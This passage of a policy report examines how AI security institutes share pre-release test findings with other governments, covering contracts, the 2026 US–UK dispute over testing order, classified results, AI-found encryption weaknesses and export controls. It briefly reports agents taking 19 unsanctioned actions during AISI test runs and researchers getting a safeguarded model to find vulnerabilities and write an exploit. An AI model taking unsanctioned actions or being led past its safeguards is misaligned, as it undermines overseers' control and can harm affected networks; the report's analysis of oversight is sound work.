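The same objection applies to onward sharing. A model that can attack a hospital's network could harm patients, who are not parties to the contract that keeps the finding secret. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because a government that learns of the danger might restrict the product or advise its citizens against using it. On this view, a company about to sell its model in a country should not decide whether that country's government learns of the risk.

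The usual reply is that if AISI loses the developer's trust, it may lose access, and Britain would then have no findings to share with Kenya. Confidential testing can also protect Kenya indirectly, when the developer fixes a problem before release. These are good reasons to let the developer control transcripts and details of its safeguards, which could cause real harm if they leaked, but weaker ones to let it block a one-sentence warning, especially when the danger comes from an ability the developer cannot quickly remove from the model. The developer could reasonably have a veto over sharing technical details but only a right to advance notice of a warning.

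Mandatory testing would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill, but most leading developers are based outside Britain. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. An American company might then comply, or it might release the model later in Britain than elsewhere.

### The example case under two contracts

Under a strict contract, all non-public information about the model, including test results, would be confidential, and AISI would need the developer's written consent before sharing any of it outside the British government. If the contract instead resembled the ARIA agreement, only the developer's own software and documents would be confidential.

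| What AISI might send | Strict contract | Permissive contract |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sentence warning | Only with consent | Yes |
| The score | Only with consent | Yes |
| Transcripts | Only with consent | Yes, after removing any of the developer's secrets |
| The settings that brought out the ability | Only with consent | Yes, unless they reveal how the developer's safeguards work |
| The simulated network | Yes, if AISI built it and sends no results with it | Yes |
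| A login or the developer's internal documents | Only with consent | Only with consent |

Under the strict contract, AISI should ask on the first day for consent to share as little as possible. The developer might accept a short warning to Canada and Japan but refuse one to the European Commission, which could use the information against it as a regulator. The developer might also see no reason to tell Kenya. AISI could ask the developer to contact the remaining governments itself, or send the warning without consent and rely on the public interest defence. But a court would probably not rule until long after the release, and even if AISI won, it could lose access to the developer's next model.

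The permissive contract would let AISI warn all four partners that afternoon. AISI would still have to decide whether to send the transcripts, which might contain a working attack, and other laws could restrict what it sends. The developer would have no claim for breach of contract, but it could give notice to end the agreement. AISI would therefore have reason to consult the developer even where the contract did not require it.

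As a compromise, AISI and the developer could agree on the terms of a warning before testing starts. Their contract could list the governments to which AISI may send a one-sentence warning after giving the developer two days' notice, and require the developer's consent to share anything else. All four partners could then learn of the danger eight days before release, if the developer had accepted the Commission and Kenya on the list.

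## Who decides which government tests a model first?

A government that has its own agreement with a developer can test a model without asking another government for access. Britain and the United States have both worked this way since 2024, and they can compare their results. But no treaty or published rule determines which of them tests first, and in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to make Britain wait.

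### Parallel access

Under this arrangement, called parallel access here, a developer makes separate agreements with CAISI and AISI and gives each institute its own logins and documents. Each institute runs its own tests and reports to the developer. If the institutes want to compare results, the developer has less reason to object, because both already have permission to see the model. Comparing results still reveals something about each institute's test questions and methods, but each has the right to share its own.

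Alternatively, one government can test the model and tell the others, as AISI is considering in the example case. Every message to Canada or Japan is then onward sharing and may need the developer's consent. If Canada had its own agreement with the developer, AISI could instead suggest that Canada run the same test.

When Britain and the United States signed their memorandum in April 2024, they announced plans for a common approach to testing, possible staff exchanges and at least one joint test of a publicly available model. By the autumn, their institutes were testing unreleased models. They tested the biological and cyber capabilities of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its skill at software and AI development, and its safeguards. They tested OpenAI's o1 in the same areas except safeguards.

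These tests were only loosely joint, since the institutes ran separate tests that complemented each other. For the cyber tests, the American team used a public collection of hacking challenges, while the British team included some that the British side had developed privately. The institutes gave the developers their findings before release and published combined reports afterwards, with each institute's results under its own name. Each side therefore had its own access, questions and raw results. They visibly exchanged findings and descriptions of method. They may also have exchanged transcripts, but the arrangement did not depend on it.

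Parallel access is hard to extend to many countries because developers will supervise only a limited number of testing groups, and most of the network's smaller members lack skilled testers. Because a company provides the access, the company's home government can interrupt it without breaking any promise to an ally.

### The American framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Developers would give the US government access up to 30 days before release. The White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The tests are meant to show whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

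The White House has not published the framework, so what it says about foreign governments is unknown. It might let a developer show its model to an ally during those 30 days, forbid this, or leave the matter open. The administration's actions since June are the best evidence of the policy.

The US government can influence who tests a model first because it has so much influence over who can use it first. On 12 June, it used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request, and Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports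 that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

The dispute began when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without submitting it to AISI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same week but let AISI test it first, even though the company rates the model's cyber capability as "critical".

Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, a specialised model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to customers that pass its vetting. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company's announcement that only "a set of US organisations" had access. Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to include more American and international partners as quickly as possible. About three weeks before the press reported any White House request,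 Anthropic had therefore already linked foreign access to the US government's agreement.

Ed Davey, the leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, raised the omission in the House of Commons on 9 September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office stressed that no country could tackle these risks alone. Semafor reported that others in Britain feared the US government would become the only one to review the most advanced models.

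Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York on 22 September. That day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. It was less clear whether OpenAI had, and the company declined to comment.

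A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the United States also expected to go first "because they're American companies", and described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

If that was the policy, it does not explain why AISI could test Astra before its release. US agencies may have already finished with Astra when AISI received it. The policy may have been that the United States should test first rather than alone, so AISI would be unable to test a model before launch only when the US review left no time. This is a guess, and the administration may equally have tightened its policy during September.

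The White House then changed course. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, cites The Telegraph of 11 October as saying that developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Reuters saw this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK" but expected a fight over Britain's plans to press for international regulation.

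The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption measures only the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by then. It is also unclear whether the reversal lets AISI test a model at the same time as CAISI or only once CAISI has finished. Nobody has published a commitment that would stop the White House from making the same request again.

### How Britain responded

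The dispute strengthened an existing argument for giving AISI legal powers. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but not ruled out legislation.

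In September, Anthropic had a request from the White House and no legal duty to Britain, so complying had few drawbacks for the company. If British law had required it to submit its models to AISI, it would have had to weigh that duty against an American request with no legal force. But the White House could respond to such a law by turning its request into a binding order, perhaps through export controls, and Anthropic would then have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market.

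The law would also have to cover more than products on sale in Britain. A requirement to test models before they enter the British market would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic initially offered it only to American organisations. British networks could still be at risk from such a model if someone stole it or misused a legitimate account.

Britain could instead try to make its cooperation more valuable. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argue in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that strong British AI companies would give the government something to offer the United States and China in return for access to their technology. To prepare AISI for less privileged access, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it support private British testing firms and do more research on verification, where it could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Both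 ideas might make AISI more influential, but neither would let it examine a particular model before release if the US government objected.

At the end of November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read two passages to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

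These warnings make access to American models more important, even though they are not about access. If developers cannot prove that their safety methods work, a government has more reason to want its own experts to examine a model before release. Burnham also set out four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One is independent verification by experts who might work inside the AI companies. Embedded experts could see a model much earlier than testers who wait for a login, but Burnham did not say which countries would supply them.

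### Other governments and Mythos

Many governments worried about Mythos, but few seem to have had a chance to test it. In July 2026, AISI was still the only body outside the United States with early access, according to Cavanaugh and Singer. The first Mythos model had prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that someone could use it to attack the financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told reporters that it was serious enough to warrant the attention of all finance ministers, according to Jones.

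That was an expression of concern, not a request to test the model. The governments whose approaches are on public record mostly sought knowledge from Britain instead. In June, for example, Germany and Britain issued a joint statement, listed by AISI, on working together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. Germany would still need the developer's agreement, and perhaps Washington's, to test an unreleased American model itself.

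Some governments may have privately asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and been refused or given a confidential briefing. In its clearest public statement of terms, the company promised in September to widen access to international partners in coordination with the US government. It did not explain how a country could qualify, or whether a country's AI institute would get access before its banks and power companies. A government outside the US that wanted to test the model would not have known whether to apply to Anthropic or the White House.

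### Should the home government go first?

The best argument for letting the US test first is that a new model may be able to find flaws in software American hospitals, banks and agencies use. If US agencies see the model first, they can repair their systems before anyone else learns what it can do. They also have more influence over the developer than any foreign government, so they are best placed to get it to delay a dangerous release.

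Each additional tester also adds risk. According to eWeek, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 122 test runs over four days in July. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and there is no public sign that the incident prompted the White House's request. But a cautious American official might reasonably want to finish the first checks at home before a second team turns off some of the model's filters and connects it to the internet.

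These arguments support a short head start more than an open-ended wait. Software flaws are rarely confined to one country, since British hospitals and banks use many of the same products as American ones. The argument from nationality is weaker still, because a company being American explains why the White House can make the request, but not why the delay would make anyone safer.

The main cost of waiting is time. If CAISI had access 30 days before release and took the four weeks that the EU's code of practice recommends for most evaluations, AISI would have two days left. The order makes a large difference even if each institute needs only 20 calendar days:

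| Order of testing | When AISI can test | Time left for repairs and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| United States first | From ten days before release until the launch, half the time it needs | None |
| United States five days ahead | From 25 to 5 days before release | Five days |
| Both at once | From 30 to 10 days before release | Ten days |

In the example case, AISI finds ten days before release that the model can attack a company network. If CAISI had gone first, AISI would have just started its tests that day. It might still have found the attack before the launch, but the developer would have had less time to respond, and so would Canada, Japan, the Commission and Kenya. CAISI might have found the same attack earlier, but it would not necessarily have told them, and its results may be classified.

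Simultaneous testing is also useful to the United States. AISI has far more money than CAISI and has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. When a developer fixes one, American users benefit too. The US framework is a set of cybersecurity tests, so an institute that also looks for biological dangers and weak safeguards could catch problems the framework would miss. CAISI can study these subjects too, as it did in 2024, but it has fewer resources.

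Other governments also have reason to want a second opinion. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the resulting concerns about its independence. This does not show that anyone has altered a test result. But the White House wants American AI companies to succeed, and an ally that depends on CAISSI's judgement cannot easily tell whether politics has affected it. AISI is not necessarily neutral either, since it answers to its own government and its dependence on developers' goodwill could make it cautious, but two institutes under different pressures are less likely to make the same mistake.

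On balance, the case for letting AISI test at the same time as CAISI is stronger. The two institutes have done this before, and a narrower rule could meet the White House's stated security concern. For example, if AISI found a flaw in widely used software, it could tell the developer and CAISI first and wait a fixed number of days before telling anyone else. If a model is so dangerous that US agencies need to make urgent repairs, they could have a head start of a few days, with an end date AISI knows in advance.

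This reasoning does not apply to every government. AISI has experienced testers, a record of working with the same developers, and close ties to security agencies that already exchange secrets with their American counterparts. Japan's institute might eventually make a similar case. The European Commission can rely on its legal powers. Kenya would gain little from access to a model without the staff to test it, and would benefit more from a prompt warning from a government that had tested it.

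The White House might object to such a warning too. If it wants American systems secured before partners receive a model, it will probably want the same before AISI sends those partners a transcript of an attack. It would have less reason to object to a one-sentence warning, which Kenya could use to prepare its defences but not to carry out the attack.

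## What happens when test results are classified?

If a government classifies a test result, its AI institute can no longer send it to a partner by ordinary means, even if the developer agrees. Only people with security clearance in countries that have promised to protect the result may read it, and they need permission to pass it on. Most members of the network are outside the closest arrangements for sharing classified information. In December 2026, for example, a British official disclosed that Britain had learned through classified channels about weaknesses AI companies had found in widely used encryption. Nobody has reported that the European Commission or Kenya heard about them before the public did.

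### Why some tests are secret from the start

A tester who asks a model how to design a nuclear weapon may get a confident answer, but most testers could not tell whether it was right. A correct answer could help a government or a terrorist group build a bomb, while a nonsensical one would do little harm. Only someone with secret knowledge of how the weapons work can check the answer.

Grades are sensitive too, because marking an answer correct confirms that the method works. For the same reason, American officials who know nuclear secrets generally may not confirm or deny what others have published about nuclear weapons. The questions can also reveal information, since they show which problems the examiners think a bomb-maker would struggle with. The questions, grades and results may therefore all be classified, even though the model learned from public text.

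Biology is less clear-cut. Much of the relevant knowledge is in open journals, so civilian scientists can write and mark many of the questions. For its first published results, from May 2024, AISI used more than 600 chemistry and biology questions that experts had written for it. It reported that several unnamed models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. AISI kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, which can be done without classifying them. But to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, testers may have to compare it with secret biodefence research, and the comparison is then secret too.

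Cyber tests usually start out unclassified. They become classified when the results expose a weakness in a government's own networks or show what its intelligence agencies can do to other people's networks.

### Ordinary secrets and nuclear secrets

The ordinary American rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. To classify information, an authorized official must judge that its release could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The information must also concern one of the subjects that the order lists, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of important systems. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials may not classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

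Another condition for classification is that the government must own or control the information, or have produced or paid for it. A CAISI test report meets this condition, but a developer's test of its own model on its own computers normally doesn't. Officials can't simply classify the company's files on such a test, but they can ask the company to keep quiet about it, and they can classify what they write about it themselves.

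Nuclear weapons data is different because no official has to decide to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the uranium and plutonium that go into them. Everything in this category is secret unless the government has declassified it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The government holds that the rule applies no matter who produces the information.

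That position has had one serious test in court. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the law can bind private citizens in this way. If it can, an accurate answer from a chatbot might be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen, even though nobody with access to secrets wrote it. A tester without clearance could create a nuclear secret by accident and then commit an offence by emailing it to a colleague abroad.

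Britain has three levels as well: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Almost all government work is at least OFFICIAL, which requires only basic checks on staff, so this report counts only the upper two as classified. AISI can therefore hold a finding that is confidential under its contract with a developer but not classified. Its published results suggest that much of its work fits this description.

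### What is known about classified testing

In the best-documented programme, America's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Its experts questioned the models in a top-secret computing environment to see whether they would reveal anything useful to a bomb-maker. Axios reported this in November 2024. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published the questions, the answers or a score.

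Anthropic did publish figures from the next stage, in August 2025. Both sides wanted a filter to spot dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, but NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's engineers read it. The engineers built the filter from this list and tested it on artificial conversations. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, such as questions about nuclear power or medicine. In real use, it raised some false alarms when customers asked about nuclear news from the Middle East.

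These figures measure how well the filter works, not Claude's knowledge of weapons, which is what another government would most want to learn about. An ally could probably use the list of warning signs without seeing the secrets behind it, but NNSA would have to agree.

The TRAINS Taskforce extends this approach to other dangers. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. It lets CAISI, a small civilian office, draw on people who know the necessary classified information. The taskforce has apparently published no test results of its own.

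AISI has a similar arrangement. When the British government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it announced that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the military, and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI also formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. There are no public figures for how many of its tests are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether its published results are typical of what it finds.

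### The June 2026 restrictions on CAISI

American testing became more secret in June 2026. In the executive order that created the early-access framework, President Trump also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The NSA is the main American agency for codebreaking and electronic spying. Under the order, its director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). His summary of the order does not mention allied governments.

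On 9 June, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while officials put the order into effect, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who requested it. The reported reason was concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans.

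Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement, but argued that open findings help American researchers and companies. Open findings also let the United States warn customers about Chinese models, as CAISI did with a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. This is a good argument for publishing tests of models that are already public, and most of the tests CAISI had released were of such models. It is weaker for unreleased American models, because an attacker could exploit their flaws before the developer repairs them.

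An order to stop publishing test results doesn't classify them, so CAISI could still send an unclassified report to Britain's AISI if the developer and the White House had no objection. But Japan and Kenya had no comparable arrangement with CAISI for unreleased models, so when publication stopped, they lost the American findings they could count on seeing. If the tests themselves move into the classified process, even Britain will need a secure channel to receive the results.

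The NSA may already do much of this work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei gives no names or dates for these cases and doesn't attribute them to a particular source. If the account is right, an ally might notice that an American model came out late but not learn that testers had found something dangerous in it.

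### The weaknesses in encryption

The handling of the encryption discoveries is the clearest public example of a government passing an AI-related secret to an ally. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages. Governments were already urging organisations to replace some current encryption methods with "post-quantum" ones, which should withstand more powerful future quantum computers.

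While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. The newer post-quantum standards are not affected.

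According to VandeHei, the matter had been discussed privately since the summer. Google was also involved, to a lesser extent, and the companies informed the NSA and CAISI. The administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. The government made a request rather than giving an order, which fits the ordinary classification rules because the companies had made the discoveries themselves.

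The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a joint statement in which the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had found problems in encryption "currently in use" but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not identify the affected encryption methods. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It also listed several unapproved methods to remove, but did not say whether anyone had broken them.

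Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Whitehouse as calling the discovery new and valid. He would not name the affected methods, and said questions about who had found the weakness and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

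So the United States told at least one ally. Whitehouse did not say when it did so, or whether the NCSC received the mathematics or only a summary. His confidence that the discovery was valid suggests British experts had seen enough to check it, although they may have relied on the NSA's assurance.

The evidence on other governments is thinner:

- **Canada.** On 5 December, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) warned that AI research could affect some types of encryption. The centre belongs to Canada's signals intelligence agency, a Five Eyes member, so it may well have had a private warning, but the notice does not mention one.
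- **The EU.** The European Commission shared the Americans' concerns the day after their announcement, and German cybersecurity officials did not rule out shortening their own deadlines, as Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. Both reactions would make sense whether or not Washington had told them beforehand.
- **Japan and Kenya.** Neither government appears in these accounts.

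The reporting barely mentions the AI institutes. CAISI knew of the discoveries, according to VandeHei, but the message to Britain went from one cyber agency to another. Nobody has reported whether AISI learned of it or whether the network discussed it.

The companies and the NSA had good reason to keep the mathematics secret, because anyone who had it could begin work on an attack, while replacing the vulnerable encryption takes years. The case for delaying the general warning is less obvious. Anthropic and OpenAI are now moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A government that knew only the public advice had less reason to hurry. The NCSC did know, however, and it kept its target of 2030 for the most important systems. A few months' delay therefore probably did little harm in well-prepared countries, but may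 have done more in countries that had not yet started replacing their encryption.

That same week, Anthropic was more open with separate research, which the two companies describe as unrelated to these weaknesses. Anthropic had used a powerful model to develop a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published it on 30 November, so every government could read the result on the same day. Publication carried little risk because the attack had no practical consequences for existing systems.

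### How a secret crosses a border

A classified result must meet several requirements before a foreign official may read it. For example, an American official might want to send AISI a CAISI report marked "Secret".

The two governments first need a **security agreement**, a treaty or similar document in which each promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own. Britain and the United States have had a general one since 1961. Such agreements set out how the two countries' classification levels correspond and limit how the recipient may use the information, but they don't require either country to share anything.

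An authorised American official must then decide to release this particular report, and the decision appears on it as a **release marking**. "NOFORN" means that no foreigner may see it. "REL TO USA, GBR" allows release to Britain, and "FVEY" to all of the Five Eyes. If the marking on a CAISI report doesn't allow release to Britain, CAISI staff cannot send it to their British colleagues on their own initiative.

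Readers in Britain need **clearance**, which means the government has investigated them and judged that they can be trusted with secrets. They must also need the report for their work, and they must read it on an approved computer in a secure building. Vetting often takes months, so in an emergency only people who already have clearance can help. AISI recruits many of its researchers from AI companies and universities, and some of them may be unable to read an American report on a model they have tested themselves.

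The report is subject to **originator control**, the rule that a recipient needs the consent of whoever supplied a secret before passing it on. AISI could not forward CAISI's report to Canada without asking, even though Canada is also a US ally. Paraphrasing would not avoid the rule, because a new document based on a secret inherits its restrictions. If AISI put one paragraph of NSA material into its own report, it would need American consent to share that paragraph, and would otherwise have to remove it before sending the report elsewhere. This rule seems to be why Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA.

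Originator control slows warnings and lets the United States stop Britain from passing on much of what it knows. But the United States would share fewer secrets with Britain if it could not control where they ended up. The rule also protects Britain, since CAISI could not give AISI's secrets to a third country without British consent.

### The channels and whom they leave out

The narrowest channel is for nuclear weapons information. After the Second World War, Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb. In 1958 it relaxed the law for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July and removed its expiry date in 2024.

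The agreement lets each government give the other classified information about nuclear weapons, including their design, but neither may pass it to another country without the other's authorisation. The agreement was not written with chatbots in mind, but it covers assessments of what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons. A finding that a model could help a hostile state design one would arguably qualify. Neither government has announced using the agreement for this purpose, but if NNSA has shared its results on Claude with any ally, Britain is the most likely one.

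The Five Eyes alliance is wider in both membership and subject. It began with a 1946 British–American agreement on intercepted communications, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade. Its members have had secure networks and a shared system of markings for many years. Its cyber agencies also work together in public. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued jointly in June 2026, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. But the alliance connects intelligence and cyber agencies, not AI institutes. Testers at Canada's AI institute will see a report that GCHQ sends to its Canadian counterpart only if they have clearance and someone decides that they need it.

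Britain and Canada have begun to deal with that problem. On 13 October 2026, they renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), promises better arrangements for sharing information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The two countries also plan regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of advanced models, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

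This is the most explicit public link between AI institutes and an intelligence channel, but it remains a statement of intent. The announcement does not mention unreleased models or specify who decides what counts as sensitive, and it could not override a developer's contract or American originator control. Staff exchanges might be the most useful part, because a Canadian tester with clearance who works at AISI could help judge a result without anyone sending it abroad.

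| Channel | Network members it includes | Network members it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK nuclear agreement of 1958 | Britain, United States | Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Britain, Canada, United States | European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea |
| UK–Canada partnership of 2026 | Britain, Canada | The other eight |

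A government outside these groups may still receive secrets under a separate security agreement. Britain has had one with Japan since 2014 and one with the EU since 2021. These agreements make sharing lawful but do not make it routine. Japan, for example, extended its clearance system to economic and technological secrets only in May 2025, so it may have few AI testers cleared to read a classified British report. Britain's defence cooperation with Kenya mainly covers military training, and the two countries seem to have no published general agreement for exchanging other kinds of secrets.

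### The example case

AISI found the simulated attack in its own tests, on a network it built. If nothing in the finding comes from another agency, Britain is the originator and needs no American consent under the secrecy rules. The White House might still object, and the developer's contract still applies.

Whether the finding is classified depends largely on what AISI adds to it. A bare statement that the model can attack a company network reveals no British secret, so AISI could leave it unclassified and send it to all four partners. But if officials first ask GCHQ which British networks the model could break into and add the answer to the report, the report would probably be SECRET. Canada could receive it through the Five Eyes within hours. Japan and the Commission could receive it only if Britain approved the release and they had staff cleared to read it, and Kenya would most likely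 get nothing.

Using American information would restrict sharing further. If the NSA told AISI in confidence that the same attack worked on a common brand of router, Britain would need the NSA's permission to tell any of the four, including Canada. If the testers had instead found a danger involving nuclear weapons design, and had relied on American secrets to judge it, Canada would not be entitled to the details even as a member of the Five Eyes.

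AISI should therefore write the one-sentence warning for Kenya on the first day, from its own unclassified results, before anyone adds secret material. It could then send the classified report to Canada. If it wrote the full report first, it might spend much of the ten days asking other agencies what it was allowed to tell Kenya.

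## Do export controls apply to a foreign government's testing?

Export controls can restrict unclassified commercial technology, and they bind developers as well as officials. In June 2026, the US government used them to bar all foreigners from two Anthropic models, with no known exception for allied governments. It withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court ruled on its legality. A developer that lets AISI query a model from London probably doesn't need a US export licence today, but the Commerce Department could require one at short notice.

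### What counts as an export

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They apply to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. An export can be covered by the rules without needing a licence, as is the case for most ordinary software sent to Britain.

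"Technology" in these rules means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A company exports technology by sending it abroad in any form, including by email. It can also export technology through a "release", which means letting a foreign national see or hear enough to learn the technology. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rules therefore still apply if a British tester comes to San Francisco or joins CAISI on a staff exchange. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals.

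Handing over model weights fits these definitions well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights "the actual technology item itself". Asking a model questions remotely fits less well because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a remote user never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. BIS stated in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. Internal documents that explain a model's design are closer to weights than to a model's answers.

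### The 2025 rule on model weights

Weights briefly had their own entry on the control list. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with advanced chips. It also required a licence to export unpublished weights of the most powerful models, defined by the computing power used to train them. An exception covered recipients based in 18 allied countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan but not Kenya. The rule did not restrict remote use of a model.

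The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Lawyers disagree about the rule's current status. Harvard Law Review describes it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. If Mayer Brown is right, the government could revive the rule more easily. In either case, the government has not enforced any licence requirement written specifically for model weights since the announcement.

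### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

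The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the technique as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit.

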